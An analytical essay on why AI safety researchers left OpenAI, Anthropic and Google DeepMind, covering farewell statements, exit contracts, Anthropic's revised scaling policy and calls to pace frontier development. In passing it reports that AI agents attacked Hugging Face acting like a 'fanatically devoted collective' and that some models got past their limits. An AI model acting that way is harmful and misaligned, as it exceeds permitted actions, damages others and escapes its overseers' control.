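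Researchers have the most influence when a company cannot easily replace them, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. So employees who stay have influence partly because they might leave. A policy researcher has less of this leverage, and OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he resigned.

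Staff at some companies can also now say in public what Hinton thought he had to leave Google to say. VandeHei and Allen reported that Hubinger backed Coxon's warning about human extinction while still working at Anthropic. But a company that lets staff warn about AI in general may still stop them from publishing an embarrassing test result, and Carlini wanted the freedom to publish such results.

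### When the reason covers a complaint

Hinton's explanation is convincing partly because he corrected the *Times*. If he had been hiding a grievance against Google, he could have left the newspaper's version uncorrected. He then used his freedom to talk about AI in general, which also fits his explanation.

Brundage's motives are harder to judge. He named the burden he objected to, defended the company's right to impose some of it, and advised most people who could get a job at OpenAI to take one. Given that advice, he probably wasn't using "independence" as a polite word for disgust. But Altman and Jason Kwon, then a senior executive, commented on drafts of the post, so Brundage was unlikely to complain harshly in it. Meyer pointed out that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years, giving parts of it to newly hired executives, and wondered whether losing his economics team finally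 prompted him to leave. Brundage did not mention this as a reason, and he did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions.

Brundage also wrote in the post that he had already told executives and the board "a fair amount" about the gaps in OpenAI's preparations, but he didn't say whether they had acted on it. Some readers concluded that OpenAI's leaders had stopped listening. That is possible, but he may also have simply finished giving his advice. His criticism of OpenAI's account of GPT-2 five months later doesn't show which explanation is right, because he was responding to something the company had only just published.

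Where researchers go next is often better evidence of why they left than the tone of their farewell messages. Someone who leaves to publish freely should move somewhere with looser rules and then publish. Carlini joined Anthropic, another company with secrets to protect, which would cast doubt on his stated reason if he had not explained what Anthropic had promised him. A contract that forbids criticism can also keep complaints out of a farewell message, so their absence is weak evidence that the person had none.

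Rosie Campbell's message to her OpenAI colleagues in late 2024 gave both kinds of reason. Like Brundage, she wrote that she could pursue her goals "more effectively externally". But she linked this to his departure and to OpenAI's decision to dissolve the AGI Readiness team, which had done her kind of work. She said it broke her heart a little that she couldn't see "a place for me" to continue that kind of research at the company.

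## Departures said to have nothing to do with safety

Campbell's message included both a complaint and her plans. John Schulman, Ilya Sutskever, Lilian Weng and Joshua Achiam, who had all held senior safety or alignment jobs at OpenAI, made no complaint in their farewells. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, does not appear to have given a public reason for leaving. Commentators have often treated exits like these as protests.

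### The case for believing them

People who work on AI safety get tired, get better offers and lose interest in their jobs, like anyone else. OpenAI executives who did not work on safety left or stepped back for similar reasons during the same years. Fortune (2026) reported that Brad Lightcap, who had built much of the company's business side, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving after eight years to start something new. Another senior executive, Fidji Simo, stepped back in April 2026 because of her health. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) quotes her as telling staff that she had postponed medical tests throughout her time at OpenAI and had "pushed a little too far".

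Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, resigned on the same day in September 2024. Altman called their jobs "relentless" and "all-consuming" in a letter to staff quoted by Fortune (2024). But he was explaining other people's decisions, and Murati's later testimony about him suggests that exhaustion may not have been her only reason.

People also leave for money, although few say so in a farewell post. Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large stock packages that they could turn into cash within months, according to Fortune (2026). When several researchers left Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". Some safety staff who post vague goodbyes are probably leaving for higher pay.

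Other people want different work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2024 and left that role the following spring to become an intern on one of the company's healthcare teams. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to write code again. If he had taken the same kind of job at another company, he would have looked like another safety leader leaving in protest.

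### What the farewells said

Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. In a message quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to "hands-on technical work". He added, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." He called the decision personal and said the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment.

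In a post on 14 May 2024, Sutskever called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and expressed confidence that its leaders would build safe AGI. He said he was leaving for "a project that is very personally meaningful to me" (Moon, 2024).

Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team, wrote in November 2024 that she felt "ready to reset and explore something new", according to AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. She also had "extremely high confidence" that her team would continue to thrive.

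Achiam announced in July 2026 that he would leave on the 24th, after nine years. The Chinese news site 科学网 (2026) reports that he gave no particular reason and said only that he had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right. He wrote that people could also work for the mission outside a frontier lab, now that everyone had glimpsed part of the secret. He thought humanity's future depended on the choices people made about AGI and superintelligence, and he ended by wishing for safe AGI.

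These farewells fall into three types. Some writers say that a dispute was not their reason for leaving. Some name something they are leaving to do, such as starting a company. Others praise their colleagues warmly, give no reason for leaving, and say little else. Schulman's message fits two of these types.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | August 2024 | Hands-on alignment work, and not a lack of support | Explicit denial, with a positive reason |
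| Sutskever | May 2024 | A personally meaningful project | Positive reason |
| Weng | November 2024 | Ready for something new | Warm farewell with no reason |
| Achiam | July 2026 | Nothing in particular; the time felt right | Warm farewell with no reason |
| Heidecke | July 2026 | None known | None of the three |

A warm farewell is poor evidence that someone was content, because departing staff in every kind of job write this way. Looking back to 2018, Lightcap, who had run the business side, wrote that if someone had told him where OpenAI would be today, "I wouldn't have believed you". Achiam, whose last job was to study the risks and benefits of AI, wrote with similar nostalgia that if someone had told him nine years earlier how things would turn out, he would have marvelled at so much good news.

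### Schulman's denial

An explicit denial is stronger evidence than silence, because a false denial could embarrass the person later, and someone with a grievance who wants to avoid trouble can just thank everyone and leave. Schulman had reason to address the question because he was joining the same rival that Leike had joined about three months earlier, and some people on social media were already speculating that Altman was the reason employees were leaving (Fortune, 2024). This does not make his denial less believable, since he would have wanted to correct that impression if it was wrong.

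Schulman's career at OpenAI also fits his explanation. According to Futurism, he already led alignment work for products such as ChatGPT when Leike resigned, and he then took over the company's lead safety position. A researcher who has just taken on more management duties may well miss technical work, as Schulman's statement suggests. A sceptic could answer that someone who gives up the top safety job within months probably found it impossible. That is also plausible, but it doesn't match what Schulman wrote.

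Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, after about six months, and joined Murati at Thinking Machines. He said he had enjoyed the research environment and the people at Anthropic but had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". There is no good evidence that his farewell to either OpenAI or Anthropic was a disguised protest, and anyone who suspects this of one should probably suspect it of the other. The move counts a little against the positive reason he gave for leaving OpenAI in 2024, since Thinking Machines was not mainly an alignment company.

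Nothing made public since then contradicts Schulman's account of his own motives, but nothing independent confirms it. Other people could, however, observe how OpenAI's leaders treated alignment research. The half a dozen people who told Kahn that executives refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute would probably disagree with Schulman that those executives were very committed to it. Both accounts may be honest. Schulman's earlier work helped make ChatGPT behave well, which the company needed for its business, so OpenAI could have funded that work generously even if it gave Superalignment too little.

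### Sutskever's confidence in OpenAI's leaders

In May 2024, Sutskever said he was confident OpenAI would succeed under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Six months earlier he had voted to fire Altman, after writing the directors critical memos about both Altman and Brockman. He may have changed his mind in those six months, or he may have been polite. Either way, his praise is not much use as an assessment of OpenAI's leaders.

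The reason Sutskever gave in his farewell, that he was leaving for a meaningful project, has held up better. In June 2024 he announced his new company, Safe Superintelligence. When lawyers asked him under oath in October 2025 why he had left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" and thought a new company would suit it better. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reports that the company had raised more than $3 billion.

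Still, Sutskever never said that safety had nothing to do with it. He told the lawyers that his company would do "a new and different kind of research" but declined to elaborate, so it is unclear why he could not do that research at OpenAI. The company's name suggests that safety was part of the reason. Geoffrey Hinton, who had been Sutskever's doctoral supervisor but had never worked at OpenAI, said that month that people like Sutskever "wanted significant resources to be spent on safety" and that people like Altman did not (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

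Calcalist suggests that Sutskever left because he had lost his influence once Altman returned. A scientist in that position might start a company even if he had no worries about safety, and Sutskever could easily have had both motives.

Some journalists read too much into Sutskever's farewell, which only named a project and praised his colleagues. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, took it to suggest that he was not leaving over safety. Moon erred in the other direction, writing that he had tried to remove Altman "over safety concerns", an explanation that OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale investigation had rejected two months earlier.

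### Weng, Achiam and Heidecke

Weng's farewell is hard to test because she claimed little in it. She did not say where she was going, though she later joined Thinking Machines, as Schulman did. She expressed confidence in her own team rather than in OpenAI, a month after the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team. Most managers praise their own team when they leave, so this may not be significant, though a suspicious reader could think she chose her words carefully.

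Achiam had a more obvious possible grievance, because OpenAI had disbanded his team five months before he left. He said he could do more from outside, as Brundage and Campbell had before him. They had both linked this to problems at OpenAI, but Achiam linked it to the public's growing awareness of AI, a reason that would apply at any frontier lab.

Achiam had testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Musk once called him a jackass in front of others during a heated argument about AI safety. Colleagues, including Dario Amodei, thanked him afterwards, and he received a golden statuette of a jackass with an inscription encouraging him to keep standing up for safety. This makes it somewhat less likely that he left quietly because he was afraid of a quarrel. But Musk was suing OpenAI by the time of the trial, so telling that story was much easier than criticising his employer would have been.

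Heidecke's reasons can only be guessed from the timing, because there is no farewell to interpret. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and told staff in a memo that he was leaving, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. At the time, OpenAI was putting the safety teams under Mia Glaese. He may have opposed the merger or disliked having a new boss, or he may have decided to leave first and the company reorganised in response.

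The Next Web describes Glaese's post of vice-president of research and safety as newly created, but AI News described Weng in 2024 as having almost the same title. The arrangement may therefore have been less of a change than it appeared, which weakens the guess that it drove Heidecke out. Gizmodo suggested, as a generous reading, that the industry is immature and still working out where in the process its safety checks belong.

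### How much a friendly farewell proves

Some people with serious complaints keep quiet, so a friendly farewell doesn't prove that its author was satisfied, but that doesn't make the farewell a sign of protest.

Suppose 100 safety researchers leave a company, 50 of them over safety and 50 for other reasons. If 20 of those who left over safety complain in public and everyone else writes a friendly note, 30 of the 80 friendly notes come from people who left over safety. The chance that someone who wrote a friendly note left over safety is then about 38 percent, down from 50 percent for the whole group. If only 5 complain, the chance is 47 percent, so a reader learns almost nothing from the note about why the person left.

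The numbers are invented, but a friendly note is evidence that a departure was not a protest, as long as people with complaints are more likely to complain than people without them. It would be evidence of protest only if unhappy researchers wrote friendly notes more often than happy ones do. If a reader takes complaints as proof of trouble and friendly notes as proof of hidden trouble, no researcher could convince that reader that they left for another reason.

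A pattern of departures can be evidence about a company's approach to safety even if no one mentions safety when leaving. In August 2024, after about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left within months, Fortune argued that the departures might reveal how careful the company was being. OpenAI replied that it was "proud of our track record" on safety and welcomed "rigorous debate", but did not explain why so many people had left. If safety researchers were leaving several times as often as other researchers, they probably shared some reason for going.

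That reason could be anger about safety, but it could also be the closure of their teams or a rival that especially wanted to hire them. Turnover was high elsewhere at OpenAI too. After Schulman left, only three of its 11 founders remained, including Brockman, who had just begun a sabbatical. A fair test would compare the departure rates of safety researchers and other researchers with similar seniority, pay and years at the company.

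## Whether one company is at fault or the race between companies

Most people who criticised a company when they left in 2024 blamed OpenAI or its leaders. Several who left later blamed competition among all the frontier labs. If the problem was how OpenAI was run, new leaders might fix it, and a worried researcher could move to a more careful company. If competition pushes every lab to take risks, a new chief executive would soon face the same pressure, and it would probably take a law or a joint slowdown to change much.

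### Fifteen statements compared

The table covers 15 researchers who published a main reason for leaving. It omits Lilian Weng and Joshua Achiam, who gave no particular reason, and Richard Ngo, who said there was no single reason. It also omits Tom Cunningham, whose message became public only through unnamed sources.

The last column shows whom each author held responsible for that reason when they left, and excludes what they said later in interviews or in court. "Company" means the author's employer, "leaders" means the people running it, and "all labs" means the industry or the race within it.

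| Person | Date | Employer | Main reason | Whom it blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | Google | To speak freely about AI's dangers | No one |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Spring 2024 | OpenAI | Lost confidence that it would act responsibly near AGI | Company |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | OpenAI | A personally meaningful project | No one |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Products came before safety | Leaders |
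| Gretchen Krueger | May 2024 | OpenAI | Poor decision-making and accountability | Company |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | OpenAI | Hands-on alignment work | No one |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | OpenAI | To publish more freely | No one |
| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | OpenAI | No place left for her kind of research | Company |
| Steven Adler | January 2025 | OpenAI | The race to AGI was a reckless gamble | All labs |
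| Nicholas Carlini | March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Publishing security research had become too hard | Leaders |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | Wanted other work, including the study of poetry | No one |
| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Company |
| Joe Benton | August 2026 | Anthropic | Outsiders could not see what the labs were doing | All labs |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | Companies were racing to superintelligence | All labs |
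| David Robinson | October 2026 | OpenAI | A culture of trial and error | Company |

The single statement from 2023 blamed no one. Of the seven from 2024, four blamed OpenAI or its leaders and three blamed no one. In 2025, one statement blamed a company's leaders and one blamed all labs. In 2026, two blamed the company, two blamed all labs and one blamed no one. Statements began blaming the whole industry only in 2025, and since then they have done so as often as they have blamed an employer.

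Brundage's and Robinson's statements could easily have been counted as blaming "all labs". Brundage wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and Robinson thought AI companies in general were not careful enough. With both included, that category would have one statement from 2024 and three from 2026. Sharma's letter is vague enough that another reader might classify it differently too.

Fifteen people who chose to speak are too few to establish a trend. The mix of employers also changed over time. All seven statements from 2024 came from people leaving OpenAI, while two of the three that blamed all labs came from people leaving Anthropic. Someone who leaves a company with a reputation for caution may be more likely to blame something outside it. The pattern could therefore reflect who left rather than a change in anyone's views.

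### Evidence that companies differ

Leike and Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought all labs equally reckless. Leike was still at Anthropic more than two years later, so he presumably found it better, or at least good enough. Schulman's move is weaker evidence, since he denied leaving OpenAI over a lack of support and left Anthropic after about six months. Coxon made the same move in 2026 and considered Anthropic more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

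Campbell later testified that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If she was right, labs under similar pressure still made different choices.

Dario Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on such differences between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a "race to the top", in which a careful company sets an example and competition for staff and customers makes others copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

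Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it has some outside support. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks as models improve, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One company's choices can therefore influence at least the published policies of the others. But Anthropic weakened its own framework in February 2026.

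### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into levels and required stricter ones as models became more capable. If the company's safety work fell behind, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

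Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

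The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The measures for the whole industry are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors, in which Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has the risk under control, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is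 when pausing would hurt Anthropic most.

In a post published the same day as version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
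- It had hoped that governments would act by the time models became this capable, but federal discussion had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

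Only part of this is about rivals. A company with no competitors would still have trouble with inconclusive tests and with a security standard that nobody can meet without government help. Anthropic also said that it had implemented its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, therefore treats the change as a question of trust in the company. Anthropic can reply that it had expected governments and other companies to do more by now. That is a fair explanation,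 but it means that staff who joined because of the pledge were relying on a forecast of what others would do.

### Why a careful company might still race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its headline from a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down, and each scores the possible outcomes by how much it prefers them. If both slow down, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 1. Racing is better for each lab whatever the other does, because it scores 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both labs race and score 1, although both would have preferred 3.

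Replacing one chief executive would change nothing here if the new one scored the outcomes the same way. But the scores depend partly on what the people in charge care about. A chief executive who scored a two-way race at −1 because of its danger would rather fall behind, which scores 0, than join it. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that the world is less safe if careful companies fall behind. Stanciuc calls the result a trap rather than hypocrisy, because the people involved believe both that the danger is real and that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least.

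The Straits Times reported that Coxon had concluded that even a sincere company could not responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His departure, like Benton's, shows that moving to a company known for caution did not satisfy everyone who was worried.

### Serving staff and executives make the same argument

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automating AI research could make models improve faster than people could understand or control them. The number of signers later passed 1,300, according to Nolan. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, but did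 not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Leike and Schulman signed, as did Amodei and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen. Leike could sign without having changed his mind about OpenAI, because a person can believe both that the race is dangerous and that one company is handling it badly. Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

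State politicians soon asked for the same thing. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues called on the labs to negotiate a shared pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They had sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for a slowdown himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI progress had been speeding up since roughly the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", and a more capable group with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. Amodei rejected the idea that the attack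 was one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei proposed that every lab admit outside evaluators on the terms Anthropic had accepted for itself, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. He also thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

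Amodei did not want to stop training. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the general idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. In November Amodei outlined a law that would include a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. By the start of December there were still no new laws or real enforcement, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

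The companies can slow down to some extent without a law. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. These delays count against the strongest version of the race argument, that no lab can stop even briefly. But the delays were short, and METR still found that Anthropic's development was speeding up.

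### The charge that the plans are self-serving

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, but businesses building many small custom models could not. That is a good reason to limit the rules to the most capable models, as Amodei largely proposed. But rules limited this way would not cover the smaller models that safety advocates worry people can download and strip of their safeguards.

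In September Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred product liability to a system of official approval. Liability law makes companies pay for harm their products cause, which gives each lab a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. But it works badly for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

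Dave Karpf criticised the plan for the opposite reason. He wanted stronger government control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that every part of the proposal would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and still preparing to go public. Altman, by contrast, had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

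Karpf's most practical objection concerned the outside evaluators. He wrote that banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it, whereas Anthropic was inviting its own. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. Better pay would help only if the money didn't come from that company.

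Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, responded to critics who suspected the signers of ulterior motives. He wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. That is a reasonable answer to people who call the warnings hype, but it does not answer Karpf's objection, which holds even if Amodei is sincere.

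The race is also a convenient explanation for an executive, because it spreads the blame. Altman can endorse it without conceding anything to Leike, whose complaints were about OpenAI's own decisions. Competition may explain why OpenAI was short of chips, but not why it promised a fifth of them to one problem and never said how it would calculate that share.

### What would settle the question

Binding rules for every lab would help show whether one company or the race between companies is at fault. Compliance alone would not distinguish careful companies from careless ones, since if a law required eight weeks of testing before each launch, every company would test for eight weeks. Comparing the choices the law left open, such as how much compute each company gave to long-term alignment research, would reveal more. If all the labs became more careful once none could gain by rushing, competition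 had probably been the main problem. If one lab kept doing the minimum while the others did more, its managers would be largely to blame.

Anthropic's remaining promises offer another test that needs no new law. If the company gained a clear lead and then delayed a model until it could show that the risk was under control, that would support its claim that competition had held it back. It could no longer blame its rivals if it had such a lead and went ahead without showing this.

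The state laws now in force can do little to settle whether one company or the race is at fault, because each company still sets its own pace. Amodei's proposed wait between models would do more, since it would impose the same delay on every American lab. It would not cover Chinese companies, so a lab that cut corners could still say it was racing them.

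## What the statements leave vague, and why

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted his resignation letter on Twitter on his last day, 9 February 2026, and republished it on Substack later that week as *Why I Left Anthropic*. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say what the pressures were, who applied them or what anyone had set aside.

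### Sharma's letter

In his letter, Sharma gave names, dates and projects only when describing things he was proud or fond of, not when making complaints. He listed his work on why AI models flatter people, on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and on one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In a footnote, he recalled reading a Mary Oliver poem to three named colleagues on a team retreat in August 2024.

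| Question | What Sharma wrote | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| What worried him? | AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises" | How much of the danger came from AI, or from Anthropic |
| Who faced pressure? | He did, and so did the organisation and society | Which teams, and from whom |
| What did it lead to? | People found it hard to act on their values | Any launch, test or decision he thought was wrong |
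| When did it happen? | Repeatedly, throughout his time there | Whether it got worse, and what finally decided him |
| What did he do about it? | He worked on internal transparency and wrote two documents | What he proposed, and how managers responded |
| Why did he leave? | He had achieved what he wanted, and hoped to write and study poetry | Whether changes at Anthropic would have kept him |

Sharma's remark about pressure is a weaker accusation against Anthropic than it looks in a headline, because he saw the same difficulty in living by one's values "within myself" and in society at large.

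He came closer to criticizing the company in a footnote to that remark, where he explained that he had written about the problem in more detail in two internal documents, one called "Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability". The title suggests that he thought Anthropic needed more of both, although a company with nothing to hide can also ask for such a paper.

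Reporters filled some of the gaps. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that the safety team faced the pressures Sharma described, and that he was citing concerns about bioterrorism. Sharma had written about the whole organisation, and had mentioned bioterrorism as a risk he had helped to reduce. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the text "painfully devoid of specifics" but still found hints of tension over safety. Anthropic had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment when the site published its article, so readers could not compare the letter with the company's account.

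### What the other researchers left out

Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week as Sharma, named the product she objected to and the promises she expected the company to break. Most of the other statements are vaguer, like Sharma's. Jan Leike did not name a launch that should have waited, and Gretchen Krueger complained of poor decisions but gave no examples. Richard Ngo had unanswered questions about a year of events but did not say which events, and Nicholas Carlini kept his detailed complaints for his colleagues.

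The more specific statements are about things OpenAI had already made public. Hitzig wrote about advertising, Caitlin Kalinowski about a Pentagon contract, and David Robinson about models that had got past their limits. In their exit statements, researchers have revealed feelings, arguments and a few general facts, such as the shortage of compute on Leike's team, but hardly ever a particular decision that outsiders had not heard about.

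### Contracts that forbade criticism

In May 2024 the most obvious explanation for the vagueness was legal. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Its non-disparagement clause barred signers from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

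OpenAI enforced this through vested equity. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all of it. Many technology companies ask departing staff to keep secrets, but Piper noted that putting shares they had already earned at risk was unusual.

A separation letter told people with vested shares that to keep them, they had to sign a "release of claims agreement within 60 days", according to a passage from Piper's follow-up article that the blogger Hasnain reposted. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but this one came with the ban on criticism. According to the extracts in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the termination papers in two cases that Piper reviewed expired after only seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

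Most people signed. When one former employee refused and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his shares and instead told him it could prevent him from selling them. That is a serious threat at a private company, where shareholders cannot sell on a stock exchange and may have to wait for a sale the company arranges.

Daniel Kokotajlo also refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). When Piper wrote about him, he believed he had given up the equity, but OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

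OpenAI first said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change in policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

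Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Altman had signed other company documents that Piper obtained. Gizmodo concluded that Altman seemed to have known. Todor Markov went further in his 2025 court declaration, saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his involvement, as quoted by Fortune (2025). A signature proves only that someone had the chance to read a document, and chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have drafted. That excuse is harder to accept from Kwon, who had been OpenAI's top lawyer.

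On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the language from its exit papers and released people from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual provision also bars the company from criticising the employee. Senior people are probably more likely to have negotiated one, so the exception may cover some of those who know most. Outsiders cannot tell how many, because the original agreement forbade people to mention its existence.

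These contracts are a good explanation for silence. Several researchers left OpenAI in early 2024 and said nothing, and anyone who stood to lose millions of dollars by criticizing the company had a strong reason to stay quiet. But a ban on criticism covers vague criticism as well as detailed criticism, so people bound by one would be expected to say nothing or post a friendly farewell. The ban doesn't explain why someone would publicly accuse a company of neglecting safety without giving examples.

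The timing also counts against the idea that non-disparagement agreements kept the statements vague. Leike posted his thread six days before OpenAI released its former staff from the agreements, so either he had not signed one or he was willing to risk breaking it. Kokotajlo never signed, yet he gave his reason for leaving in a single sentence. Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler all left after OpenAI reversed its policy, and their farewells were no more detailed than Leike's.

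A ban on criticism doesn't explain what Sharma's letter leaves vague, either. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, mostly in severance agreements, and had forbidden some people to mention them. But the company said in 2024 that it had never tied the clauses to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### Promises to keep information secret

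A confidentiality agreement allows a former employee to criticise the company but not to reveal what they learned at work. They can write that the company neglects safety, but they cannot prove it with an internal document or test result. These researchers' public statements fit that restriction much better than they fit a ban on criticism. OpenAI's reversal lifted its ban on criticism but left the duty of confidentiality in place.

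Sharma's footnote is the clearest evidence. He wrote that he would like to share the two documents but was "bound by internal confidentiality agreements". The detail that readers found lacking in his statement is therefore in those documents.

Confidentiality duties can last for years. In October 2026, Ivan Vendrov published *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), about a junior job he held there between October 2022 and May 2023. He explained that he favoured emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembered them best and partly because sharing them did not break the spirit of what he had signed. In one scene, which contains nothing about any model, a co-founder tells him over a chat after lunch that serious people in Washington are watching AI closely and that "They trust me." A confidentiality agreement can therefore shape a memoir even when its author wants to be candid.

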